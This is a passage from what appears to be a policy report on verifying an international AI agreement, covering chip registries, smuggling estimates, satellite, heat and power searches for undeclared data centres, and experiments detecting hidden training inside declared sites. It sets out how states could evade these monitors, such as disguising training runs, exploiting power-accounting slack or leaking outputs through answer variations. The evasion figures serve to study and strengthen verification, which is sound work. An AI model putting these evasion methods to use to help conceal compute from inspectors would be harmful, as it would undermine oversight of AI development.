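### Registries, location checks and random inspections

A registry would give each chip an entry when it leaves the factory. In the system that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, the registry tracks the chip through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored building, and the authorities refuse transfers outside the system unless there is a good reason to allow them. Buyer and seller would both report each sale, so a chip reported as sold but not as bought would show up quickly.

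Inspectors could begin by visiting declared data centres. Scher and Thiergart propose that they count the chips there and install cameras to make sure none are removed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of their work compares this to inspections under the START nuclear treaties and says it could start almost immediately with current technology. The obstacle is political, since governments and companies would have to let foreign inspectors in.

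Location checks would need less access. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is within 1,500 km. Slow cables can only make a chip seem further away than it is, so a chip in Inner Mongolia cannot pass for one in Texas by delaying its answer. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the chip's key could fake its location, for example by putting the key in an ordinary computer in the declared building and moving the chip elsewhere. MIRI adds that current chips are not built to resist a well-resourced attacker who tries to extract the key.

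Location checks could show that a chip sold to Malaysia is now in China, but they would struggle to show that a Chinese or American chip had moved from a declared building to an undeclared one 50 km away, since the move adds well under a millisecond to the chip's reply time. This imprecision is a serious limitation for finding an undeclared parallel system within a state's own borders, though Scher and Thiergart count it as an advantage because states may not want to reveal exact sites.

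Random inspections would cover part of this gap. Inspectors pick entries from the registry and ask to see those chips at short notice. If a fraction *f* of the registered chips is missing and inspectors check *n* of them, then:

chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of registered chips are missing, 300 checks give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, however many chips are registered. Those checks take a few days. But if a state with 500,000 registered chips has removed only sixteen, inspectors would have to check about 85,000 to have the same chance.

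Inspectors can test a registry's correctness by sampling its entries and checking that the chips are where they should be. To test its completeness, they would have to pick chips they come across in server rooms, repair shops and second-hand markets and look them up in the registry. A single working chip with no entry would show that the registry is incomplete. Finding no such chip would be weaker evidence that it is complete, because inspectors can pick only from places they know about.

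### Chips that the records might miss

Any registry would start late, since over 20 million H100-equivalents were already in circulation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's sales records go back only to 2022 for Nvidia and to 2023 or 2024 for other makers. Koopmanschap and Barten reply that states would have to declare their existing chips when they joined, and that inspectors would need to search for hidden stock only once if new production was under control.

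Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chips from before 2026 will make up about 37 per cent of the total by the end of 2026 and 15 per cent a year later. But 100,000 hidden chips can do the same work whatever their share of the world's stock. They become less of a threat only as they wear out, which takes several years.

Chip smuggling is already large enough to distort chip records. American export controls have restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022, and three groups have estimated how many reached China anyway.

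| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

*Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) presents all three estimates and notes that they fit within one another's ranges. But the estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so a mistake by CNAS could have affected all three. Reported cases, most of them not yet proven in court, add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The rest of Epoch AI's figure depends mainly on how much smuggling goes unnoticed, and Epoch AI guesses that investigators detect between 10 and 80 per cent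 of it. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, likewise says that the diverted chips it found in public records almost certainly understate the total.

Most smuggled chips were first sold lawfully, so they are probably already in the world total, but under the wrong owner. If China left them out of both its import figures and its stock, its account would still balance, and the shortage would appear in the country they had passed through. Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia found the equivalent of some 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the other 50,000 went to China. National trade figures have similar gaps. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia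 in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving.

An agreement between the United States and China alone would therefore leave out some of the most useful records. If the agreement included the transit countries, inspectors could do much better than today's investigators, who have no registry and no help from Beijing. But a government that decided to cheat could protect its smugglers, which would make detection harder.

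Chips that China makes for itself are a separate problem, because a state could leave the same chips out of both its production and stock figures. Outsiders already know little about China's computing infrastructure, which is partly why Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures in their comparison of AI systems as lower bounds.

Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks that share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Even so, 4 per cent of every 10 million H100-equivalents Nvidia produces is 400,000, enough for four very large clusters. Records from foreign suppliers of memory and equipment can help put a limit on estimates of Chinese chip production, but they will become less useful if China learns to replace those suppliers.

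Some independent evidence suggests that the Chinese total is roughly right. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents and the 1.12 million in the ownership data together make up nearly 9 per cent of the world stock. A separate Epoch AI study, based on customs records, finds that about 10 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, though the two figures do not measure quite the same thing.

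The customs study estimates that 72 per cent of the world's stock of AI chips is in the United States, so the accounting problem is larger there. If the world stock is 20.2 million H100-equivalents, an error of 1 per cent would be about 145,000 H100-equivalents in the American account and 20,000 in the Chinese one. Chinese negotiators would therefore have good reason to ask the United States for more accurate records than China offered in return.

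Consumer chips would be outside most of these schemes. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out gaming processors and ordinary computer processors, and MIRI says that most are not yet powerful enough to need monitoring. This is reasonable for training a large model, because slow connections between gaming cards are a severe handicap, but less so for running one. At half a byte per parameter, Large 4 takes up about 525 GB, so twenty gaming cards with 32 GB of memory each could hold it. They would be slow and inconvenient, but a headquarters that wants only a few pages of unlawful advice might accept the delay. A registry of every gaming card would have to cover millions of private owners to stop a careful state from using a roomful of cards this way.

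### Why the accounts must become more accurate each year

Two trends work against the inspectors. The stock of chips is growing, so an error of 1 per cent covers more of them each year. Each violation also needs fewer chips as AI methods become more efficient. The number of violations that an error could hide is:

(error × total stock) ÷ chips needed for one violation

Suppose the stock of chips grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, in line with sales, and the number of chips needed for a violation falls to a third each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite for training a model of a given ability. The number of violations that a given percentage error could hide then rises by a factor of 7.5 each year. An error of 1 per cent that could hide two violations today could hide about 15 after one year and more than 110 after two. To keep the number at two, inspectors would have to reduce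 the error to 0.13 per cent after one year and 0.02 per cent after two. Either trend may slow, but the same error could still hide as many violations a few years later.

The H100-equivalent is also becoming a worse guide to what a chip can do, because it measures only arithmetic. Inference also depends heavily on memory and on the connections between chips. Epoch AI, whose newer index takes these into account, finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A hidden stock of recent chips could therefore run more copies of a model than its size in H100-equivalents suggests.

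Koopmanschap and Barten point out that tracking each chip from the factory works however few chips a violation takes. This is a strong argument for starting a registry early, since a chip with a complete history remains accounted for even if the threshold falls to a hundred chips or ten. The registry would not, however, account for chips sold before it began. MIRI expects that states will also have to widen the definition of an AI chip as algorithms improve, and each time they do, inspectors will face another stock of older chips that nobody has tracked.

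### From a remainder to an upper limit

The most useful result of a chip balance is an upper limit on hidden capacity. In the example of the country with 720,000 expected chips, inspectors could not find 30,000. If they think the records could be wrong by 20,000 in either direction, up to 50,000 chips may be hidden. (The limit assumes that the country has not kept a whole production line out of the accounts, and it covers only the types of chip that the agreement counts.)

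If at most 50,000 chips are missing, they can't form a secret cluster of 100,000, but they could still supply a training project like Mistral's, which used 3,800 chips, or many sixteen-chip machines. Inspectors also can't tell whether the missing chips are together in one building, spread over fifty, or broken and forgotten.

Inspectors found 690,000 chips in the same country, nearly fourteen times as many as it could be hiding. Counting them establishes where they are and who owns them, but not which models they run, because a chip looks the same whichever model is running on it. Even if inspectors accounted for every chip, the forty-first system could be running in a declared data centre on chips they had already counted.

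## Satellite images, heat and power: searching for undeclared sites

A chip balance can show that 30,000 chips may be missing, but not where they are. If a state is running those chips, they are in a building that uses electricity and gives off heat, and satellites can photograph that building without the state's permission. How much the photographs reveal depends mainly on the size of the site.

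### What a data centre looks like from above

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features in combination distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory. The chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment extends outside, onto the roof or the ground nearby, as rectangular units with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row along the building. A substation connects the site to the electricity grid. In the United States the substation is usually an open grey lot full of metal frames and cables, but in China it is often inside its own building.

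The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives more ways to avoid misreading the images. A huge building with only lorries and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse. Generators have no fans on top, so analysts can tell them apart from cooling units. Most of these features are visible in images where each pixel covers 50 cm. The small fans on an air-cooled chiller (a machine that draws heat out of the building and blows it away) generally require a resolution finer than 30 cm.

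Analysts can also estimate a site's size by counting its cooling units:

power used by computers = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated that they could remove 210.5 megawatts (MW) of heat. A permit listed almost exactly the same capacity. About 80 per cent of Epoch AI's power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value if the analysts identified the equipment correctly. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook one kind of cooler for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

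A data centre is easiest to spot during construction. Most take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, and the work changes a wide area of ground. The Federation of American Scientists followed a 100 MW site at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, using free or low-cost images. Two construction yards were visible in May 2024, five months before the developer announced the project. In April 2025 the developer said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows builders had not finished the foundations. Images taken during construction can also reveal the layout of the halls before the roof hides it.

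Ajman was an easy case for the inspector, however, because the analyst already knew which patch of desert to examine. The same report concludes that such imagery is not well suited to finding data centres from scratch. It works better for checking an owner's claims about a known site. In Memphis, for example, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Elon Musk's xAI data centre, which had been offered permits for 15.

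### How the signs fade with size

Koopmanschap and Barten work out what would be observable at sites of several sizes if nobody tried to hide them. They allow about one kilowatt of power per H100.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | What it could pass for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | Long rows of large units around very big halls | Little except another large data centre |
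| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Few buildings of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or a concrete pad | A hospital, hotel, supermarket or office |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | A few ordinary air-conditioning units | Almost any commercial building |

The change between 10,000 and 1,000 H100s matters most. Cooling towers are economic only above about 5 to 10 MW, so smaller sites rarely have them. A site with 10,000 H100s needs a building of only about 2,000 square metres, and a row of tall towers beside such a small building would look odd. According to American survey figures, 3 per cent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones.

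Cooling equipment is already a fairly faint sign at 10,000 chips. Each of the towers in Omaha can remove about 30 MW of heat, so one tower could cool three sites of that size. An analyst might be looking for one or two pieces of equipment in a large industrial district.

Below that size, the main problem is the number of similar buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten say a 100-chip site could hide among millions of ordinary American businesses, but they give no exact count. Suppose a country has 5 million commercial buildings with the same mix of equipment as American ones. About 150,000 of them (3 per cent) would have central chillers like those of a 1,000-chip site, and more than 2 million (43 per cent) would have packaged air-conditioning units like those of a 100-chip site.

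The sizes in the table also change over time. Koopmanschap and Barten expect newer hardware to fit the same computing capacity into smaller sites, so a building whose size suggests 10,000 H100-equivalents today may hold considerably more in a few years.

### What one image classifier can establish

The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests largely on a single classifier, published in 2025 by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, that sorts images by whether they show a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it detected every site in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the smallest was a university's computing cluster.

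These results are consistent with the argument about cooling towers, but they don't show how large a site must be for the classifier to detect it. The largest site it missed was 3.2 MW, and the sample contained none between that and 10 MW, so the threshold could be 4 MW or 9 MW. Four misses are also too few to show that the classifier can't detect sites below 10 MW, because one that found half of all small sites would still miss four out of four about 6 per cent of the time.

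The perfect score above 10 MW is only as strong as the number of sites behind it, which Koopmanschap and Barten do not state. If a classifier finds all *n* sites in a test, the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible, at the usual 95 per cent level, is:

highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 26 per cent with ten sites and 3 per cent with a hundred. An inspector would want to know which figure applied before calling a region clear.

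Koopmanschap and Barten also give no false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary buildings that the classifier wrongly labels as data centres. This rate matters because a program could detect every data centre by flagging every building. In a national search, false alarms could matter more than misses. If the classifier wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of 5 million would produce 5,000 false leads to investigate.

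Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis. They argue that it is enough to show that detection is possible at 10 MW, but not to establish the smallest site anyone could detect. The first claim needs qualifying, because someone must already have known that the sites in the test were data centres. A classifier's success with undisguised buildings is weak evidence that it would recognise a data centre that a state had altered to look like something else.

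A government could afford the images. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, one set covering China's 9.6 million square kilometres would cost about $144 million. Sharper images would cost more, but a government could still pay for them more easily than it could check the leads.

### What Epoch AI has mapped

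The largest public attempt to locate AI data centres began in November 2025, when Epoch AI published a map of 13 large American sites. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put their combined capacity at about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15 per cent of all that chip makers had delivered. By September 2026 the map covered 86 sites. Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 6 November 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 78 per cent. The estimated share tripled in a year, even though the total was growing quickly.

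Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites, covers mainly the United States, and generally leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, so the remaining 55 per cent does not measure what researchers looked for and failed to find. It has also concentrated on sites far larger than those that are difficult to detect. Epoch AI's *Data centers* lists 99 sites with a total capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, an average of about 206 MW each, or twenty times Clymer's threshold.

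The 45 per cent figure is equally weak evidence of how well a search for secret sites would go, because Epoch AI usually starts from a public lead, such as a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes the team going through satellite images, building permits and other local legal documents. In one case, after The New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, the researchers searched Madison County, noticed freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. A state hiding a data centre would not publish a permit and could use a different design.

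The images did lead to some discoveries. While looking for a Meta data centre in an Ohio business park, the researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they had not known about. This is closer to what an inspector would have to do, although a business park with many data centres is a likely place to find more.

Epoch AI also describes Amazon's standard data centre as an exception to the rule about cooling. It has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Amazon chose the design for ordinary commercial reasons, so a large site can lack the most useful sign even when nobody is trying to hide it. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips generate more heat in less space.

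### Following the electricity and the heat

Data centres run day and night, so their electricity use is high and unusually steady, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. An inspector with access to a utility's records could search for that pattern even if satellite images showed nothing unusual.

The pattern narrows the search but doesn't prove that a site is an undeclared data centre. A utility can see a steady 10 MW load, but smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or about 75 MW each. They also cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, probably an undercount because it misses many in China and many that companies run for themselves. Above 100 kilowatts, the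 estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000. That excludes cold stores and supermarkets, whose refrigerators also run continuously.

Inspectors could get these records only if the utility cooperated, but the state may own the utility or generate its own power. The generators may also not be next to the computers. For example, 404 Media notes that xAI powered a data centre in Memphis partly with gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi.

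Koopmanschap and Barten recommend using electricity records and satellite images together because the two are independent. A building that looks ordinary may have unusual electricity records, and one with ordinary records may look unusual. The combination works well against undisguised sites but less well against deliberate concealment. A government that hides the cooling equipment will presumably think to hide the electricity use too, so one plan can defeat both checks.

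Heat seems harder to hide, because nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to work out whether a site is operating, but a drone needs permission to fly there. Satellites don't need permission, but many record heat only at low resolution. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives a resolution of 100 metres for the American satellite Landsat-8 and 3.5 metres for the newer commercial HotSat-2. A building of 2,000 square metres would fill a fifth of one Landsat pixel but about 160 HotSat-2 pixels. The sharper image might reveal that a supposedly empty warehouse was warm, but it would not show whether the heat came from chips or from another source, such as ovens.

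### Could a state put a data centre under the sea?

In a September 2026 study, Teague and colleagues examined one hiding place in detail, the seabed. Engineers have already put computers there in sealed steel capsules cooled by the surrounding water. Microsoft ran 864 servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates commercial capsules off Hainan. Teague and colleagues asked whether a state could train a frontier model this way with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and whether anyone would notice.

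Power and cooling are manageable. Such a cluster would need 150 to 200 MW, well within what undersea power cables already carry. Maintenance is the harder problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one roughly every half hour. On land, a technician can often fix the fault by unplugging a connector and cleaning it. Nobody can do that inside a sealed capsule on the seabed, so the state would have to install a lot of spare equipment or keep raising capsules to the surface.

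Microsoft's servers failed at about an eighth of the normal rate, apparently because the capsule contained dry nitrogen and no people to knock parts loose. But the servers had no GPUs, and Teague and colleagues point out that a better atmosphere does not prevent the optical faults that cause the most problems in large training clusters.

They then consider how outsiders might detect such a site at each stage.

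| Method | During construction and repair | During operation |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs and radar | The most useful method: they show shipyards, cable-laying ships and visits to the site | Cannot see the capsules |
| Thermal satellites | Nothing to detect before the computers run | Unlikely to work except in shallow, calm water |
| Listening devices | Not assessed | Could work within about 5 to 20 km, but cannot easily identify the source |
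| Sonar from small underwater vehicles | Not assessed | Can image the capsules, but the host state would probably notice |

Construction is the weak point because few organisations can do it. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar steelwork. Perhaps 20 to 30 of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships can handle the heavy power cables. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and analysts can use radar images to find any that stop broadcasting. But if a state laid the cable before an agreement began, the chance to detect the work this way would already have passed.

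The thermal estimate can be checked with a short calculation:

rise in temperature = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of the site × depth of mixing)

Suppose a site 100 metres wide releases 200 MW of heat into a current of 0.17 metres a second, and the heat mixes to a depth of 10 metres. Warming a cubic metre of seawater by one degree takes about 4 million joules, so the water warms by about 0.3 °C. The sea surface varies by that much naturally. In a still lake, the study's estimate is a rise of between 0.7 and 2.4 °C, which a satellite might detect.

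Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply, and a floating sensor could pick this up several kilometres away. But ships, wind farms and pumping stations produce the same hum. The sensor would also usually have to be inside the state's territorial waters, which extend 22 km from shore, so an agreement would need to permit it. Teague and colleagues suggest that refusing such a clause would look suspicious. It might, but navies have other reasons for not wanting foreign microphones near their coasts.

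The study concludes that the seabed is an unlikely choice because a state could hide computers more easily underground or in an ordinary industrial building, where lorries can deliver the equipment and technicians can walk in to repair it. This is convincing for training, but the maintenance argument is weaker for running a finished model, since operators can divide that work among many separate machines and lose one without stopping the rest. A state that wanted only 1,600 chips might need just one or two of the 2 MW capsules that the study assumes. It would still need a cable ship, though, so a warehouse would be simpler.

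### Sites that a state has disguised

All the evidence from Clymer and Epoch AI concerns data centres whose owners were not trying to deceive anyone, whereas the owner of a building housing an undeclared parallel system probably would be. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they think hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 cannot be ruled out if a state is actively concealing them. Scher and colleagues sound more confident, and expect sites of this size to be fairly easy to find.

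Part of this disagreement is about the standard of proof. A site can be hard to hide and still be impossible to rule out, because a search that would probably find it could also miss it. The rest comes from a lack of evidence. No published test has measured how often analysts find disguised data centres, and Koopmanschap and Barten themselves say that the effects of concealment are very uncertain.

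Their caution seems right for the lower end of the range. A site with 10,000 chips needs about 10 MW and a modest building, and many existing factories have both. A state that converted one would not have to clear land and might not need a new power line. North Korea hid its centrifuges at Yongbyon in much the same way, inside an old fuel workshop. At 100,000 chips, the state would have to explain well over 100 MW of power and heat, along with years of deliveries. It might be able to explain one of these, but it would have to explain all of them for as long as the site ran.

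Inspectors who already suspected a particular building could also place sensors nearby to pick up vibration from fans and compressors, even from equipment underground. Koopmanschap and Barten class this as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search, because someone has to choose where to put the sensors, and damping could defeat them. Intercepting a site's communications has limited promise because the heaviest traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the building, and a state can keep that network disconnected from the outside world.

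Intelligence agencies may do better than these public studies suggest. They can choose when to photograph a place, as they did with Iraq's calutron magnets. They also keep old photographs, like those that revealed the buried storey at Yongbyon, which the inspected state cannot alter. Archived images of a data centre might show cooling equipment before it was covered, or the layout of a hall before it had a roof. The agencies keep secret how small a site they can find, so negotiators have no published detection rate on which to base a threshold.

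## Monitoring experiments: undeclared work inside declared data centres

A state can run an undeclared system on chips that inspectors have already counted. Suppose a defence ministry declares a site with 10,000 H100s and says all of them run its restrained model. An unrestrained copy the size of Mistral's Large 4 needs sixteen of those chips, or 0.16 per cent of the total. Engineers could set sixteen chips aside permanently, or run the copy on a larger group for an hour each night.

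To rule out undeclared work inside a declared data centre, inspectors have to account for what the chips do as well as where they are. This is subgoal 2.A in the framework by Baker and colleagues. Researchers ran several experiments on this in 2026. Most tried to detect hidden training, which is easier to detect than a hidden copy of a finished model.

### Telling training from other work

During inference, data passes forward through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change and takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about three times as much computing as inference for the same amount of text.

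In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari tested whether ordinary chip readings can be used to distinguish training from other work. They used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. None of these exposes the weights or the data. They recorded the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, then trained a classifier to identify which runs were training. It was right 98.2 per cent of the time.

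They also staged a five-round contest. In each round they disguised training in new ways, tested the disguises against the existing classifier, and then retrained it on the results. In the fifth round, the side hiding the training could study the classifier's inner workings.

| Round | Detected before retraining | Detected after retraining on the same disguise | Detected after retraining on other disguises only |
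|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4 | 71–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 5 | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

The last column matters most, because a state would presumably choose a disguise that inspectors had never seen. The average in that column was 92.2 per cent over all twenty families of disguise. When the disguised training ran on several chips at once, the classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of it, which is encouraging because training a large model takes many chips. The results assume that nobody can falsify the readings, and ensuring this would require secure hardware that does not yet exist. They also come from single servers with at most eight chips, running a narrower range of work than a real data centre handles.

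The lowest figure, 43 per cent, was for light retraining, which changes only a small set of parameters and may be all that a state needs to remove a restraint. At the rates used earlier, retraining Large 4 on a billion tokens would take 64 H100s about three and a half hours, or roughly 0.09 per cent of the daily capacity of the ministry's 10,000 chips.

False alarms would also be a problem on a large site. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the 30-second stretches that contained no training. If the same rate applied to 10,000 chips doing honest work all day, inspectors would receive about 880,000 false flags. They could ignore isolated flags or demand stronger evidence before acting, but either change would make a short job easier to miss.

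### Sensors that the state does not control

Inspectors could avoid relying on a chip's own readings by attaching a sensor to its power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) did this with an Nvidia H200 in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that their classifier was 97 per cent accurate on model families not in its training data. The detection rate fell to between 48 and 88 per cent for disguised light retraining, but a second test, which looked for individual weight updates, raised it to at least 98 per cent.

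Kimpson's own experiment used a detector that flagged any departure from the current recorded during declared work, rather than one taught to recognise training. This suits the completeness problem better, since inspectors do not have to guess in advance how a state might cheat. The test used one H200, a very small model of 168 million parameters and 23.4 hours of recordings. The recordings included 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The detector caught all of them, usually within about three seconds.

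It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time. A busy site serving many models would be a much harder test.

The method also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the alarm stayed on for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle, so inspectors would soon have noticed the problem. Hidden training in the recording is more dangerous, because the detector could then treat training as normal and stay silent. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording, and later run some training themselves to check that the alarm sounds. In one faulty set-up, the detector flagged 0.17 per cent of known training, compared with 100 per cent when it was working. But a detector that flags obvious training during this check can still miss training mixed with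 other work.

Putting a sensor on every chip would be a large job, so researchers have also looked at using one power meter for a whole building. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that tracks this rhythm even as it drifts. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data.

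The best disguise tested hid training from the detector in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result. However, all the power data came from a simulation, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could set off the detector. The detector also looks for one dominant training run and treats smaller ones as background, so a run using 64 of 10,000 chips would probably escape it.

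### Does the declared work explain the electricity?

Inspectors could instead ask whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity a site uses. This is the second half of compute accounting, after the count of chips. The difficulty is that the energy needed for a calculation varies with the number format, the chip's voltage and where the data sits in memory, and the operator controls all of these. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much room this leaves:

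largest hidden work = (uncertainty in energy for declared work + uncertainty in overhead) ÷ lowest energy per unit of hidden work

Suppose a site declares 100 units of work. That work could take anything from 0.8 to 1.2 kilowatt-hours per unit, a range of 40 kilowatt-hours in total, and the energy for fans and idle equipment is uncertain by another 10. If the state runs its declared work as efficiently as possible and can do hidden work for 0.5 kilowatt-hours per unit, it can hide (40 + 10) ÷ 0.5 = 100 units. It could then do twice as much work as it declares while its total electricity use stayed within the range expected for the declared work alone. The amount of hidden work is also limited by how much spare time the chips have.

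Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips were similarly discouraging. In the worst case, a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed one because capacity is measured in the declared number format, and chips work faster in less precise formats. The 1.16 figure is a cautious upper limit that real schedules might never reach, but Kimpson and colleagues also found a schedule that would hide at least 0.41 times the capacity.

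The limit fell to 0.059 under the strictest conditions, which included letting inspectors rerun the declared work and observe how the chips were running. If that figure held for the ministry's site, up to 590 of its 10,000 chips could still be doing undeclared work. Those chips could run 36 copies of Large 4, which could handle about 1,800 tasks at once if each copy handles fifty, as assumed earlier.

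The declared amount of computation may be misleading. Scher and Thiergart note that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. An operator could honestly report a run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips had performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Inspectors would have to repeat part of the run to find out whether the difference came from repeated calculations or from other work.

Inspectors could also install network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, and compare the traffic with the declared jobs. Baker and colleagues list the analysis of this traffic as an unsolved problem. The taps would also have to be in the right places. A sixteen-chip copy of a model fits in two standard servers, so taps on the cables between parts of the site might miss most of its traffic.

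### Why the right kind of work can still be the wrong model

Even if every sensor worked perfectly and inspectors knew that the ministry's chips had done only inference all year, they would not know whether the restrained model or an unrestrained copy had been running. Removing a restraint changes the values of some weights, but the copy has the same number of weights and performs the same calculations in the same order, so it needs the same memory and the same number of operations per token.

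Power use would be almost the same too. Multiplying different numbers takes very slightly different amounts of energy, so the change might leave a trace, but detecting it would require much finer measurements than any attempted in these experiments. Answer length would not help much either. A three-page attack plan is much longer than a two-sentence refusal, but the declared model also writes three-page answers to lawful questions.

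Kimpson's detector would probably classify the unrestrained copy's activity as declared work, because the two are physically almost identical. Telling training from inference can help enforce a ban on secret training, and it might catch a state removing a restraint. But once the altered model exists, inspectors need evidence of which weights produced which answers.

### Sealed records of the data

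Part of that evidence could come from a record of everything that enters and leaves the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published a design for this at Oxford in April 2026. It would work in four steps:

1. All data entering or leaving the computers passes through a gateway, which overwrites the parts of each message where an operator could hide information and sends messages on at fixed times.
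2. The gateway computes a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the inspectors.
3. The state keeps the data itself.
4. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes and the state must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which checks the data without showing it to them.

If the state changed a record in the meantime, its hash would no longer match. A passive splitter in the optical cable gives the state a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so it can confirm that they receive only hashes. Both sides supply the random numbers the gateway needs, so neither can use them to carry a message. Neither government has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

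Nobody has built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues describe its components, many of which exist in other industries, and have simulated part of it in software at about 39 megabits a second. A single data-centre cable commonly carries 100 gigabits a second, which is more than 2,000 times as fast. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, and they call for someone to build one.

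The design makes it hard to get the results of undeclared work out of a building, but does not prevent the work. It is more useful against violations that require moving a lot of data out. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 busy chips could still leak up to 40 megabits a second through tiny variations in its models' answers. At that rate, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take more than two days, but a few pages of unlawful advice would take a fraction of a second. An officer working inside the monitored area could also read the advice on a screen there, without it passing through the gateway.

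The design also assumes that data has no other way out, such as a radio transmitter or a signal sent along the power lines. Guards and physical inspections would have to ensure this.

### Checking answers against the declared weights

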